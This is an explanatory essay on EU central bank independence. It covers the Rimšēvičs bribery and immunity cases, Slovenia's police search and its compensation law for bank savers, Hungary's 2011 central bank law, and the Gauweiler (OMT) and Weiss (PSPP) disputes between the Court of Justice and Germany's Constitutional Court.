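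Rimšēvičs then claimed immunity. EU officials cannot face legal proceedings for what they do in their official capacity, and according to Bloomberg (2021), his lawyers argued that this protection was almost limitless for a member of the Governing Council, like a foreign diplomat's. The Latvian court trying him referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in *Judgment in Case C-3/20 LR Ģenerālprokuratūra* (2021) that a governor who commits fraud, corruption or money laundering is not acting in an official capacity. Prosecutors may proceed if they find that the conduct was manifestly outside a governor's official role.

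The judges also warned against a "too broad" reading of immunity, according to Courthouse News, because it would extend to police investigations and put EU officials virtually beyond the reach of criminal law. Kokott had suggested wider protection in 2018, under which the police should not detain a Governing Council member unless the Council had first waived the immunity. Rimšēvičs also lost at the European Court of Human Rights, a separate court in Strasbourg. According to ECHRCaseLaw's *Arrest and detention of former central bank Governor for 46 hours*, the court found in November 2022 that his detention had been lawful.

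Rimšēvičs's trial opened in November 2019, shortly before his term expired. On 20 December 2023, a court in Jūrmala convicted him and sentenced him to six years in prison, according to The Baltic Times' *First instance court slaps real jail term on former central bank president* (2023). The Riga Regional Court upheld the sentence on 1 September 2026, according to Daily Baltic's *Appeals court upholds prison sentences in Rimšēvičs bribery case* (2026). He still denies the charges.

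LA.LV's *Apgabaltiesa negroza pirmās instances spriedumu bijušā Latvijas Bankas prezidenta Rimšēviča un būvuzņēmēja* gives the prosecution's account. In 2010 a shareholder of Trasta offered Rimšēvičs a paid holiday in Kamchatka, Russia, in return for help with Latvia's financial regulator. Two years later Rimšēvičs asked for €500,000 for further help. He received only the first half, in cash, because he did not deliver everything he had promised. Some of the regulator's decisions seemed to suit Trasta and others did not.

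The Court therefore reinstated a man whom two Latvian courts later found to have taken bribes, and he kept his post for the last ten months of his term. That was a real drawback, and Kokott herself had written that a corrupt governor's continued presence would seriously threaten the ECB's work. But Latvia could probably have avoided it by sending the recordings. Without seeing the evidence, the judges could not tell a sound case from a fabricated one. If they had simply trusted the Anti-Corruption Office, any government with a compliant prosecutor could have removed a governor it disliked.

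But the limit on immunity could let a hostile national prosecutor describe an unwelcome policy decision as a crime, because prosecutors are the first to judge whether a governor's conduct was official. The two rulings together deal with this risk reasonably well, because even if the prosecution goes ahead, the state cannot suspend the governor without evidence that will satisfy the Court of Justice. When the Court gave its immunity ruling in the Latvian case, Slovakia's governor, Peter Kažimír, was also facing a bribery charge, which he rejected.

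### Police in the archives

Slovenia's banking crisis led to two disputes that tested two other kinds of protection. In 2013 and 2014 the country's central bank, Banka Slovenije, rescued several failing commercial banks. To limit the cost to taxpayers, it cancelled the banks' shares and their subordinated bonds, which a failing company repays only after its other debts. Many small savers lost their money, and prosecutors began to investigate central bank officials for abuse of office.

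On 6 July 2016, acting on orders from a Ljubljana court, police searched Banka Slovenije. They took the governor's e-mails and the electronic files on his computers from 2012 to 2014, whatever their subject. The central bank objected that these included documents from the ECB's archives, which a protocol to the treaties makes inviolable, and that the police needed the ECB's consent. The police continued without involving the ECB.

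The Commission sued Slovenia and won in December 2020. In *European Commission v Republic of Slovenia* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the ECB's archives do not have to be in Frankfurt. Zieliński (2025) calls the resulting definition very broad, because it covers papers that a national central bank keeps, even those it wrote itself, if they concern the system's common tasks. A governor's mailbox was bound to contain some of these papers.

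The Court left prosecutors a way to seek the documents. Slovenia could have asked the ECB for access, and the ECB would have had to cooperate in good faith. Slovenia broke its obligations by taking the documents without the ECB's agreement and by failing to work with the ECB afterwards to undo the damage.

The Court ruled almost four and a half years after the search. By then the investigators had long had the files, and although the Court could declare that Slovenia had broken the law, it could not undo their having read them. Article 14.2 gave Rimšēvičs a faster and more powerful remedy because it let him and the ECB sue directly and, on the Court's reading, have the ban annulled. For the seized files, the Commission had to bring an ordinary infringement case against Slovenia.

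### Sending the bill to the central bank

The people who had lost their shares and bonds also wanted compensation. In 2016 Slovenia's Constitutional Court ruled that the law gave them no effective way to challenge the cancellations and told parliament to provide one. In 2019 parliament passed a compensation law that made Banka Slovenije pay, although the ECB had warned during drafting that this could amount to monetary financing.

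The law allowed investors to sue for damages if the cancellation had been unnecessary, or if it had cost them more than the bank's insolvency would have. People on low incomes could instead claim a limited payment without proving that the central bank had done anything wrong, provided they gave up their other claims.

Banka Slovenije challenged the law, and the Constitutional Court asked the Court of Justice for a preliminary ruling. On 13 September 2022, the Court of Justice held that the damages scheme was not monetary financing so long as the central bank had to pay only for a serious breach of its duty of care. Rescuing commercial banks is not one of the common tasks of the European System of Central Banks (ESCB). Under Article 14.4 of the ESCB Statute, a national central bank that takes on such work does so on its own "responsibility and liability", so it may have to pay for its serious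 mistakes.

The payments to people on low incomes, by contrast, were social policy. A state may decide to help small savers who have lost money, but governments normally pay for that out of taxes. By charging the central bank, Slovenia was using central bank money to meet a public obligation. Article 123 TFEU forbids this, even though the money would have gone straight from the central bank to the savers.

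The Court also objected to how the law would raise the money. All of Banka Slovenije's profits from 2019 onwards were to go into a special reserve. If that ran out, the bank would have to use up to half of its general reserves, and then borrow from the Slovenian state at interest. The Court held that this arrangement breached Article 130 if the sums were large enough to impair the bank's ability to carry out its tasks. A central bank needs reserves to absorb losses on its monetary operations. Without them, it might have to ask the government for money and would then find it harder to resist the government's wishes on interest rates.

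The Court's argument about reserves was more political than accounting-based. A finance minister might pressure a central bank by offering to refill its reserves on certain conditions, even if the bank could carry on with negative equity. How much a central bank needs reserves to operate is open to doubt, because it can create the money to pay its bills in its own currency. The Czech National Bank worked with negative equity for most of the 2000s without losing control of inflation. A central bank in the euro area is less free, though, because it can't decide by itself to create more euros.

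In March 2023 the Slovenian Constitutional Court repealed the law. It had asked the Court of Justice for guidance and followed the answer, so this override failed without any conflict between the two courts. The repeal left the savers without a compensation law again, more than nine years after the first cancellations.

### Warnings, reports and a loan for Hungary

Most disputes never reach a court. Article 127 TFEU requires national authorities to consult the ECB on draft laws in its fields, including any that affect their central bank. The ECB publishes its opinions. They are not binding, as Slovenia showed, but they give governments public notice of legal objections that the Commission or a court can later take up.

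The ECB also reviews existing laws. At least once every two years, it publishes a Convergence Report on the countries that are still due to adopt the euro. The June 2024 report found that the laws of Czechia, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Sweden still fell short of the treaty requirements. Such a finding matters a great deal to a country that wants the euro. Bulgaria passed a new central bank law in 2024 and joined in January 2026. Sweden has been in the EU since 1995 and shows little interest in joining the euro, so the ECB's criticism has almost no consequences for it.

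Hungary's central bank came under stronger pressure after Viktor Orbán's government took office in 2010. The government soon cut the pay of the governor, András Simor, by about three-quarters. At the end of 2011, parliament passed a new central bank law despite objections from the ECB and the Commission. The law allowed a minister to attend meetings of the council that sets interest rates, required the bank to send the government its agendas in advance, and allowed for another deputy governor. A related constitutional provision would have let the government merge the central bank with the financial regulator and place a new chief above Simor. Article 14.2 was of limited use because none of these measures dismissed him, even though together they would have reduced his authority within the bank.

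The Commission opened infringement proceedings against Hungary on 17 January 2012. Hungary was also seeking a loan from the EU and the International Monetary Fund, which would not start formal negotiations until the government dealt with their concerns about the central bank. Hungary amended the law that July, and the dispute ended without a judgment. The treaties gave the Commission its legal case, but Hungary probably gave way within months because it needed the money.

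When Simor's term ended in March 2013, Prime Minister Orbán chose his own economy minister, György Matolcsy, as the next governor. Article 14.2 did not prevent this, because Simor had served his full term.

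## What did the Court of Justice decide in Gauweiler?

In Latvia, Slovenia and Hungary, national authorities had interfered with a central bank. In *Gauweiler*, by contrast, thousands of German citizens accused the ECB itself of taking too much power when it promised to buy the bonds of struggling euro countries. Nobody had given the ECB an order, so the case tested the limits of its powers more than its freedom from instructions. But its independence became part of the argument about how strictly judges should review its actions.

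### Outright Monetary Transactions

The ECB's first bond-buying programme, in 2010, calmed investors only for a while. By the summer of 2012, interest rates on Italian and Spanish government bonds were so high that the ECB thought investors wanted compensation for the risk that the euro would break up and Italy or Spain would repay them in a new, weaker currency. On 26 July, ECB president Mario Draghi told a conference in London that the bank would, within its mandate, do "whatever it takes to preserve the euro".

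*Outright Monetary Transactions and the stability mandate of the ECB* (2016), a case note in the *Common Market Law Review*, argues that fear of this kind can fulfil itself. Investors who doubt a solvent country demand higher interest. The government then has to cut spending, which causes a recession, and the recession weakens public finances until the doubts are justified. A country with its own currency can have its central bank create money to repay its debts, but a euro country can't. The economists Paul De Grauwe and Yuemei Ji found that measures of solvency, such as debt relative to national income, left much of the surge in rates unexplained. A buyer with unlimited money can stop such a panic, and it may not have to buy anything if investors believe that it will.

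The ECB gave a narrower justification. It said high government bond rates were blocking the transmission of monetary policy, the process by which its own interest rate affects firms and households. When those bond rates rise, banks' borrowing costs rise too, because banks compete with governments for investors' money. Banks also hold government bonds as assets and use them as collateral, so a fall in bond prices makes it harder for them to borrow and reduces the capital they can lend against. An ECB rate cut might therefore do little for borrowers in a country such as Spain.

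On 6 September the ECB announced the new plan, Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT), and set out its terms in a press release, *Technical features of Outright Monetary Transactions* (2012). The ECB would buy bonds only on the secondary market, and only those of countries that were meeting the conditions of a programme with the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), the euro states' rescue fund, or its predecessor. It would concentrate on bonds with one to three years to run, and it set no advance limit on the amount. As in 2010, it would drain an equal sum of money from the banking system. It would also accept the same treatment as private creditors if a country could not repay in full. The Governing Council kept full discretion over when to start and stop buying.

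The ECB never used the programme, but the announcement alone removed much of the fear. One member of the Governing Council voted against the programme, and most observers believed it was Jens Weidmann, the president of the Bundesbank.

### A voter's right to limited government

The case is named after Peter Gauweiler, a conservative member of the Bundestag, the German parliament. The other claimants included a group of more than 11,000 citizens and the Bundestag's Left Party. The claimants could not challenge the ECB directly in a German court, so they complained that their own government and parliament had done nothing to stop the plan, and argued that the Bundesbank must not take part in it.

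The claimants relied on Article 38 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, which guarantees the right to vote in Bundestag elections. In 1993 the Federal Constitutional Court had held that this right protects more than the act of voting, because an election means little if parliament has given away the decisions voters are supposed to influence. The Bundestag had transferred monetary policy to the ECB but kept economic policy. The claimants argued that if the ECB was now making economic policy, it was using a power over Germans that their representatives had never given it.

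Six of the eight judges were willing to hear this argument. Gertrude Lübbe-Wolff dissented because no legal rule specified how the German government should respond. The government could express disapproval, sue the ECB or leave the euro, and she thought judges had no basis for ordering any of these. The other dissenter, Michael Gerhardt, warned that the court's approach could lead to a general right to have the law enforced, which the Basic Law does not contain. Wendel (2014), in *Exceeding Judicial Competence in the Name of Democracy*, also criticised the court for stretching its powers of review.

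On 14 January 2014 the Federal Constitutional Court made its first preliminary reference to the Court of Justice, and said openly that it thought OMT probably broke the treaties. The plan aimed to lower the interest rates of selected states, whereas monetary policy normally applies to the whole euro area. It also ran alongside the ESM's rescue programmes and served a similar purpose without parliamentary control. The judges thought it probably got round the ban on monetary financing as well.

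They did accept that OMT might be lawful if the Court of Justice interpreted it narrowly. The ECB would have to rule out sharing in any reduction of a country's debt, limit the amount it bought, avoid distorting market prices where possible, and leave the conditions of the rescue programmes intact. But some of these limits could have made the promise useless, because investors who know how much a central bank is prepared to buy can bet on it reaching that limit.

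### How a press release came before the Court

The Court of Justice gave its judgment in *Gauweiler and Others* (2015) on 16 June 2015. Seven governments, the European Parliament, the Commission and the ECB had argued that there was nothing to review, because a press release has no legal effect and the ECB would have to adopt further legal acts before it could buy any bonds.

The Court answered that a national court decides for itself whether it needs a ruling, and that German law allows people to sue in advance to prevent irreparable harm. It had accepted similar references from British courts about EU laws that Britain had not yet put into effect. It also avoided deciding whether the press release was a legal act by asking whether the treaties permit "a programme such as that announced in the press release". The judges could assess the plan from the press release and the ECB's unpublished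 draft decisions.

This part of the judgment has received less attention than the rest, but it matters because OMT worked through its announcement. If the courts had needed to wait for the first purchase, the ECB could have influenced bond markets for years without any judge being able to examine the plan.

Italy objected that the German court did not regard itself as bound by the answer, so the Court of Justice would only be giving advice. The Court replied that its rulings bind the national courts that request them.

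### Telling monetary policy from economic policy

The EU has exclusive power over the euro area's monetary policy, while economic policy belongs mainly to the member states. The treaties give monetary policy an objective and a set of instruments but do not define it. To distinguish the two, the Court used a test from *Pringle*, its 2012 ruling on the European Stability Mechanism. The test classifies a measure mainly by its objective, and then by the means it uses.

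The ECB had said OMT was meant to protect the transmission of monetary policy and keep that policy the same across the euro area. The Court reasoned that a central bank whose decisions have no effect in some countries can't keep prices stable, so repairing transmission serves the ECB's primary objective. The plan might also help hold the euro area together, which is an economic policy aim, but the Court treated this as an indirect effect that did not make the plan itself economic policy.

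The means were easier to justify, because Article 18.1 of the ESCB Statute lets the ECB buy and sell securities. No treaty provision requires it to buy every country's bonds at once, so it could reasonably buy only the bonds of countries where monetary policy transmission had failed.

The link to rescue programmes was harder to justify, because the Court had said in *Pringle* that the ESM was making economic policy when it bought government bonds. The same purchase would now count as monetary policy if the ECB made it. The Court called the difference in objectives decisive. The ESM buys bonds to protect the stability of the euro area, while the ECB may buy them only as far as price stability requires. The Court added that the conditions stopped the ECB's purchases from undermining the reforms that governments had agreed to.

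Advocate General Pedro Cruz Villalón was uneasy about the ECB's role in the rescue programmes. The ECB helped to negotiate and monitor them alongside the Commission and the International Monetary Fund, so it would have been judging whether a country qualified for ECB bond purchases. According to Hinarejos (2015), in *Gauweiler and the Outright Monetary Transactions Programme*, Cruz Villalón wanted the ECB to withdraw from that work as soon as it activated OMT. The Court did not discuss the point.

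### Discretion, reasons and proportionality

A monetary policy measure must also be proportionate, meaning it suits its aim, goes no further than necessary, and its disadvantages do not outweigh its benefits. How much this test restrains the ECB depends on how closely judges apply it. The Court said that the ECB "must be allowed" a broad discretion because it has to make technical choices, forecasts and complex assessments. The judges would intervene only if the ECB had made a manifest error or gone manifestly further than necessary.

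In return, the ECB has procedural duties. It must examine all relevant facts carefully and impartially, and give adequate reasons for its decisions so that the people affected can understand them and the Court can review them.

OMT passed each part of the test. The Court found no manifest error in the ECB's view that fear of a break-up had pushed up some countries' rates. The German court had pointed out that experts disputed this analysis, but the Court of Justice thought disagreement was normal in monetary policy and did not prove a mistake. The Court also found that the plan did not go too far, because the ECB could buy only short-term bonds from countries already in a rescue programme and had to stop once transmission was working again. Given these limits, the ECB did not have to set a maximum amount beforehand, since doing so might have made the plan less effective. The Court spent only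 one sentence on whether the disadvantages outweighed the benefits, stating that the ECB had weighed the interests involved but not what those interests were.

### When buying a bond amounts to lending

The Court was stricter about monetary financing. It held that the ECB may not get round Article 123 TFEU by buying government bonds on the secondary market in a way that has the same effect as buying them directly from governments.

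If a bank knew for certain that the ECB would buy a new Spanish bond from it next week, it could pay the Spanish government almost any price for the bond without risk. The bank would then be only an intermediary, and the ECB would in effect be lending to Spain. The ECB told the Court that, to prevent this, it would wait for a minimum period after a bond's issue before buying it and would not announce its purchases or their amounts in advance. The Court relied on both safeguards. It accepted that OMT would still affect the price of new bonds, since any purchase on the secondary market does, and monetary policy could not work without such effects.

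The Court also considered the purpose of the ban, which, according to the documents from the drafting of the Maastricht Treaty, is to make governments manage their budgets soundly. A plan that removed the pressure to do so would therefore be unlawful even if the ECB never bought bonds directly from governments. The Court concluded that OMT kept enough of that pressure because governments could not count on purchases, had to be able to borrow from investors, and had to meet the conditions of their rescue programmes. The ECB could also sell the bonds at any time.

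The German court had also worried about losses. The Court of Justice answered that central banks inevitably take risks when they trade in markets, and that the ESCB Statute provides for losses without capping them. The ECB could therefore accept the same treatment as other creditors.

### Did the ECB define its own mandate?

Critics say the Court let the ECB define its own powers. When the case returned to Germany, the Federal Constitutional Court (2016) raised "serious objections" to the judgment, chiefly that the Court of Justice had taken the ECB's stated objective at face value and then given the ECB wide discretion to pursue it. Together, those two rules could let an EU body extend its own powers by describing its aims carefully. The German judges also objected that the Court had considered each sign of economic policy separately, without assessing what the signs amounted to together.

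The Bundesbank gave the critics some of their best arguments in its evidence to the German court. It said that nobody can divide a country's interest rate into a justified part and an irrational part. It also pointed out that the ECB would stop buying a country's bonds if that country broke the conditions of its rescue programme, even if monetary transmission there was still failing. Repairing transmission would therefore depend on a government's budget policy, which cast doubt on whether transmission was the plan's real purpose. The German court added that almost every government debt crisis disrupts transmission, so the same argument could justify rescuing almost any euro country.

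The ECB defended the conditions by pointing out that several governments had failed to carry out promised reforms during its first programme. It believed that purchases would work only if governments did not counteract them. This reasoning is economically sensible, but it implies that monetary and economic policy were hard to separate.

Defenders of the ruling say judges are in no position to second-guess a central bank's forecasts. Hinarejos considers the ECB's expertise and independence good reasons for judicial restraint, and notes that most commentators on the German reference wanted the courts to check only whether the ECB had acted rationally. She also argues that any line between monetary and economic policy would have been somewhat arbitrary, because the treaties separate two things that overlap in practice.

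The defenders are right about the forecasts, because a court had no good way to choose between the economists. They disagreed about how much of the rise in interest rates came from panic, and some attributed even the spread of the crisis between countries to real economic weaknesses. But whether an aim belongs to monetary policy is a legal question, and the critics have the stronger argument on it. Draghi had publicly promised to preserve the euro, which sounds a lot like the objective that made the ESM's purchases economic policy. The Court could have asked the ECB to explain the difference, and it would not have needed its own forecast to do so.

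The ruling limits the ECB's power, since the bank can no longer lawfully run such a programme without safeguards. But the ECB had itself presented these safeguards to the Court, as Hinarejos points out, so the judges mostly held the bank to its own description of the plan.

### Independence as a reason for stricter review

Both courts started from the 2003 OLAF judgment and agreed that judges must be able to check whether the ECB has stayed within its tasks, but they disagreed about how strict that check should be.

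The German court treated the ECB's independence as a reason for stricter review. It reasoned that voters can't remove central bankers or change their decisions, and that the Basic Law allows this only because an independent bank is better at protecting the value of money. The exception should be no wider than that reason requires, so judges should read the ECB's mandate narrowly and review its actions strictly. On this view, courts should police a body's powers more closely when a treaty gives it more protection from politicians. The Court of Justice never answered this argument. It based the ECB's discretion on the technical difficulty of the work and referred to independence mainly as protection against political pressure.

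The German argument has merit, because a body that nobody can overrule shouldn't also decide the limits of its own authority. But strict review would pass some of the ECB's decisions to judges, whom voters can't remove either. Lübbe-Wolff made a similar point in her dissent, calling it an anomaly for a few independent German judges to take a decision with incalculable consequences for the whole euro area.

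The claimants also argued that the ECB had compromised its own independence, because tying its purchases to rescue programmes made it dependent on government decisions. The Court replied that the ECB had chosen this condition "in a wholly independent manner". A central bank may take account of government policy, provided that no government makes it do so.

A victory for the claimants could have led to political pressure on the ECB. The German court had said that if an EU body clearly exceeded its powers, the government and the Bundestag would have to use legal or political means to get the decision reversed. Suing the ECB in Luxembourg would have been proper, but pressuring members of the Governing Council would have been much harder to reconcile with Article 130.

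### The German court accepts, with conditions

On 21 June 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the complaints, despite its objections. Under its case law, it could declare an EU act ultra vires only if the act *manifestly* exceeded the EU's powers. It found the Court of Justice's reading "at least tenable" and thought the safeguards limited OMT sufficiently.

The German Constitutional Court then listed six conditions that the ECB's purchases must meet before the Bundesbank may take part in them, and attributed all six to the Court of Justice. Some were stricter than anything the Court of Justice had clearly required.

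| Issue | German proposal, 2014 | Court of Justice, 2015 | German conditions, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | No unlimited purchases | No need to set a limit before the programme starts | A limit from the outset |
| Timing and notice | Avoid distorting market prices where possible | A minimum wait after a bond's issue, and no advance announcement | The same, with the wait defined from the outset |
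| Keeping bonds until they fall due | Possibly unlawful | Allowed where the objectives require it | Only in exceptional cases |
| Sharing in a debt reduction | Ruled out | Allowed | Not on the list |

The remaining conditions were that the countries concerned could still borrow from investors, and that the ECB would stop buying bonds and sell those it had bought once it no longer needed the programme. The German government and the Bundestag would also have to monitor any purchases.

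Achim Wambach, president of the economic research institute ZEW (2016), called the ruling "a wise middle course". The economist Volker Wieland would have liked the judges to keep more distance from the Court of Justice's reasoning, and noted in the IMFS's *Volker Wieland* (2016) that they could restrict only German institutions.

That limitation matters less than it might seem, because the Bundesbank is the largest national central bank in the euro area. The ESCB Statute obliges it to follow the ECB's instructions, while the German ruling forbids it to join in purchases that break the six conditions. If the two had ever conflicted, the Bundesbank would have had to disobey either the ECB or its own constitutional court. It never faced that choice because OMT was never used, so the German judges could accept a ruling they disliked with little consequence. But in 2020, when the dispute concerned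 bonds that the ECB had already bought, they refused to accept the Court of Justice's ruling.

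## Why did Germany's constitutional court reject the Weiss ruling, and what followed?

When the German judges accepted the ECB's earlier programme in 2016, the bank had never used it, but it was already spending tens of billions of euros a month on government bonds under another one, the Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP). The Court of Justice upheld the PSPP in 2018, in a case named after one of the complainants, Heinrich Weiss. On 5 May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court refused to follow that ruling. By seven votes to one, it found that both the ECB and the Court of Justice had exceeded their powers. The German court had claimed the right to make such a finding since 1993 but had never used it.

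### Two trillion euros of bonds

In December 2014, consumer prices in the euro area were 0.2% lower than a year earlier. The ECB was then aiming for inflation below, but close to, 2%. A long fall in prices makes debts harder to repay and gives people a reason to put off spending. The ECB had little room left to cut interest rates. According to the text of its decision, reproduced in *Heinrich Weiss and Others v Bundesregierung and Others* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2018), the ECB also thought that buying private assets alone would not do enough. In January 2015 it announced that it would buy government bonds as well, and it began buying them on 9 March.

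The central banks paid with newly created money. The ECB expected investors who had sold their bonds to buy other assets and banks to lend more, which would make credit cheaper and raise spending and prices. The PSPP deliberately increased the total amount of money and spread purchases across the euro area by a fixed formula, whereas Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT) would have left the total unchanged and helped only countries in a rescue programme.

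The pace varied with inflation. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 5 May 2020* (2020) gives these monthly averages for the wider programme, which also included private bonds:

| Period | Net purchases per month |
|---|---|
| March 2015 to March 2016 | €60 billion |
| April 2016 to March 2017 | €80 billion |
| April to December 2017 | €60 billion |
| January to September 2018 | €30 billion |
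| October to December 2018 | €15 billion |
| January to October 2019 | None, but the central banks replaced bonds that fell due |
| From November 2019 | €20 billion |

By 8 November 2019 the central banks had bought €2,088 billion of securities under the PSPP, about four-fifths of the wider programme.

Several rules limited what the central banks could buy. They could hold at most 33% of each issuer's debt and 25% of any one bond issue, with the second limit raised to 33% in November 2015. When a government can't repay, its bondholders vote on whether to accept less, and a large enough minority can block the deal. The ECB wanted to hold less than that blocking share, because voting to forgive a government's debt comes close to financing it. The bonds also needed a minimum credit rating, and the central banks had to wait an undisclosed period before buying newly issued bonds.

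The ECB made 10% of the purchases and the national central banks made 90%, divided according to their shares in the ECB's capital. The Bundesbank's share was 26.4% in 2019. Each national central bank bought its own country's bonds, apart from some issued by international bodies, and bore any losses on its country's bonds alone. The central banks would share losses on only a fifth of all purchases. Losses from an Italian default would therefore have fallen mainly on Italy's central bank. This mattered when German judges asked whether the programme could cost German taxpayers money without the Bundestag's consent.

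### What the Court of Justice held in Weiss

The complainants included Peter Gauweiler again and a group of more than 1,700 people led by the economist Bernd Lucke. In July 2017 the Federal Constitutional Court referred five questions in their case to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. The Court of Justice had ruled in *Gauweiler* that a monetary measure may have "indirect" economic effects. The German judges wanted a stricter line between monetary and economic policy. They proposed that an effect should no longer count as indirect if the ECB could foresee it with certainty and knowingly accepted it.

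On 11 December 2018, the Court of Justice refused to bar the ECB from measures with foreseeable economic effects. A central bank can raise inflation only by changing what people borrow, spend and invest, and government bond rates influence almost every other rate in the economy. The ECB always foresees such effects, because they are how the policy works. Barring such measures would have left the ECB unable to act against falling prices.

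The Court then asked whether the programme was proportionate, giving the ECB the same broad discretion as before. It found no manifest error in the ECB's view that large purchases would help to raise inflation, given the studies and the experience of other central banks that the ECB had cited. It also found that the programme did not manifestly go too far, because interest rates were already near their floor, the purchases were temporary, and they did not favour particular countries. The Court saw no sign that a smaller or shorter programme would have worked as well or as quickly.

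The Court gave the least attention to the last part of the test, whether the disadvantages outweighed the benefits. It said the central banks had weighed the interests involved, and then discussed only the risk of losses on the bonds, not the effects on savers, house prices or pension funds. Earlier in the judgment, however, it had relied on the published accounts of the Governing Council's meetings, which in its view showed that the ECB had considered possible side effects, including on governments' budgets.

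The Court applied the safeguards from *Gauweiler* to the question of monetary financing. According to its press release, *The ECB's PSPP programme for the purchase of government bonds* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2018), everyone could foresee that the central banks would buy many bonds, but no bank could be certain that they would buy the particular bond it held. Governments still had reason to manage their budgets carefully, because the programme could end, leaving them to borrow without its help. The Court also allowed the central banks to keep bonds until they fell due, and to buy bonds with negative yields, on which a government repays less than it borrowed.

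It declined to answer the fifth question, about the central banks sharing all losses, because the programme contained no such rule.

### "Not comprehensible"

The Federal Constitutional Court accepted that the Court of Justice normally has authority to interpret EU law, and that German judges must follow its interpretation even when they see weighty arguments against it. It recognised one exception, for rulings that are "simply not comprehensible" and thus objectively arbitrary. Such rulings, it held, go beyond the task the treaties gave the Court of Justice and do not bind anyone in Germany.

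When they applied that exception to *Weiss*, the judges repeated their 2016 objection that the Court of Justice accepted the ECB's stated aims and then gave it broad discretion to pursue them. They could accept a generous reading of the ECB's powers if a serious proportionality test compensated for it. But in their view, a test that ignores nearly all of a programme's economic effects can't show whether the ECB is intruding on the member states' powers. Under such a test, the ECB could do almost anything by announcing an inflation target and choosing an instrument listed in the ESCB Statute.

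The judges added that in other areas of law, the Court of Justice considers a national rule's actual effects when deciding whether the rule indirectly discriminates, hinders trade between member states or amounts to state aid. They saw no reason to exempt the ECB from the same scrutiny.

They also used the ECB's independence as an argument for judicial limits. The wider the bank's mandate, the more reason governments and interest groups have to lobby it, so a court that refuses to set limits may expose it to political pressure to use its freedom. This is a good argument, because a finance minister has little reason to pressure a central bank that plainly lacks the power to help, and Article 123 works partly for that reason.

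The criticism of *Weiss* was fair up to a point, since the Court of Justice said it would weigh costs and benefits and then barely did so. But thin reasoning does not make a judgment arbitrary, and the German judgment contains evidence against its own verdict. The German court noted that the Court of Justice generally does not review the final stage of proportionality, and it conceded that the light standard used in *Weiss* may fit settled case law in other fields. The Court of Justice may have been wrong to apply its usual test to a new case, but it is hard to call the result incomprehensible.

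### What the ECB had failed to show

After setting *Weiss* aside, the German judges reviewed the ECB's decisions themselves. They agreed that raising inflation was a legitimate aim and that bond purchases could serve it, but objected that the decisions contained no forecast of the wider economic effects and no assessment of whether the benefits justified them.

The German judges listed several effects of the bond-buying programme. Cheap borrowing changes the terms on which governments make their budgets. Banks become healthier when central banks buy risky bonds from them. Savers lose income, property prices rise, and firms that would otherwise fail stay in business. The programme might also become impossible to end without endangering the euro, which would leave the ECB dependent on governments' decisions.

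Critics have pointed out that this list reflects the worries of German savers more than those of the whole euro area. It hardly mentions people who found jobs or bought homes because credit was cheap. But the judges said they could not tell whether the harms outweighed the benefits until the ECB showed its reasoning. The ECB could therefore fix the defect by explaining its decision better, without changing any purchases.

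That remedy does not fit well with the court's finding. To declare an EU act ultra vires, the court requires a manifest breach that significantly shifts power away from the member states. If the ECB had really moved into economic policy, a well-written explanation would not have reversed that. If it had only explained itself badly, it is hard to see how power had shifted. The judges could have replied that proportionality sets the limit of the ECB's powers, so nobody knows whether a programme exceeds them until someone has assessed its proportionality. That would justify asking for more information, but hardly the conclusion that the ECB had already exceeded its powers.

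### Why the monetary-financing claim failed

The complainants lost on Article 123, the issue many of them cared about most. The German court thought the Court of Justice had weakened several of its own safeguards. The ECB had announced the size of its purchases in advance and had sold almost no bonds before maturity. It kept the waiting period secret even afterwards, so outsiders could not check it. It also had no binding plan for ending the programme.

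Still, the judges found no manifest evasion of the ban. They relied chiefly on the 33% limit, which kept the central banks from becoming any state's majority creditor, and on the division of purchases by capital shares, which kept them from directing help to a state in trouble. The judges also warned that a later decision to share all losses would violate the German constitution, because the Bundestag might then have to rescue the Bundesbank over decisions that others had made.

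The part of the judgment about limits on holdings may restrict the ECB more than the better-known demand for reasons, because the ECB can meet that demand by writing its reasons down but would have to give up some flexibility to keep within a limit. The court specified that its ruling did not concern the separate measures the ECB had adopted in March 2020 against the economic effects of the pandemic.

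### The orders

The court formally ruled against the German government and the Bundestag. It held that they had violated the complainants' right to vote, as it had interpreted that right since 1993, by doing nothing about the ECB's missing assessment. It required them to take steps to ensure that the ECB carried one out.

The order that alarmed the markets appeared in the court's reasoning. It barred the Bundesbank from taking part in the programme after a transitional period of at most three months, unless the Governing Council adopted a new decision showing that the programme's effects were not disproportionate. Without that decision, the Bundesbank would also have to arrange to sell the bonds it had already bought, possibly over a long period and in coordination with the other central banks.

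The other central banks could have continued without the Bundesbank, but the programme would have lost its largest participant, and its purchases depended on capital shares. Investors might also have wondered whether Germany would stay out of the next programme.

### Two courts, each with the last word

The Court of Justice has held since 1987 that it alone can declare an EU act invalid. Three days after the German judgment, it took the unusual step of issuing a statement, in which it repeated this rule and warned that divergent national rulings would endanger the unity of EU law. The French and German central banks, for example, could not jointly carry out a bond programme that was valid in only one of their countries.

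In the German court's view, EU law applies in Germany because the Bundestag approved the treaties, and it approved only certain powers. If an EU body uses a power it never received, that approval does not cover the act. It holds that the member states remain the "Masters of the Treaties". If none of their courts could check the limits on EU powers, the EU could in effect amend the treaties through interpretation, without the unanimous consent that Article 48 requires.

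The political scientist Höpner (2020) accepts that the Court of Justice ranks above national courts within the EU's powers, but argues that this ranking makes no sense when the limits of those powers are themselves in dispute. He is right that the ranking can't settle the matter without circular reasoning, but the German answer is circular too. It uses the German constitution to decide what 27 states agreed in a common text, and each of the other 26 could use its own constitution and reach a different result. The German court acknowledged this danger and said it would use its power rarely.

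The practical case for Luxembourg is stronger. States that share one currency need one answer, and the treaties name the court that gives it.

### An instruction from "any other body"?

Article 130 bars a national central bank from taking instructions on its common tasks from any government "or any other body". Nobody has tested in court whether a constitutional court's order counts as such an instruction.

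Article 130 contains no exception for courts, and buying bonds for monetary policy is plainly a common task. The German court ordered the Bundesbank to stop buying and, if necessary, to sell. A minister who sent the same instruction by letter would have breached the article. The Court of Justice's ruling on the Slovenian police search, seven months after the German order, also supports applying the article to courts, because the Court found Slovenia in breach of EU law even though a national court had ordered the search. If the article does not cover judges, a government that controls appointments to its constitutional court could use that court to impose demands on the central bank that the government may not make itself.

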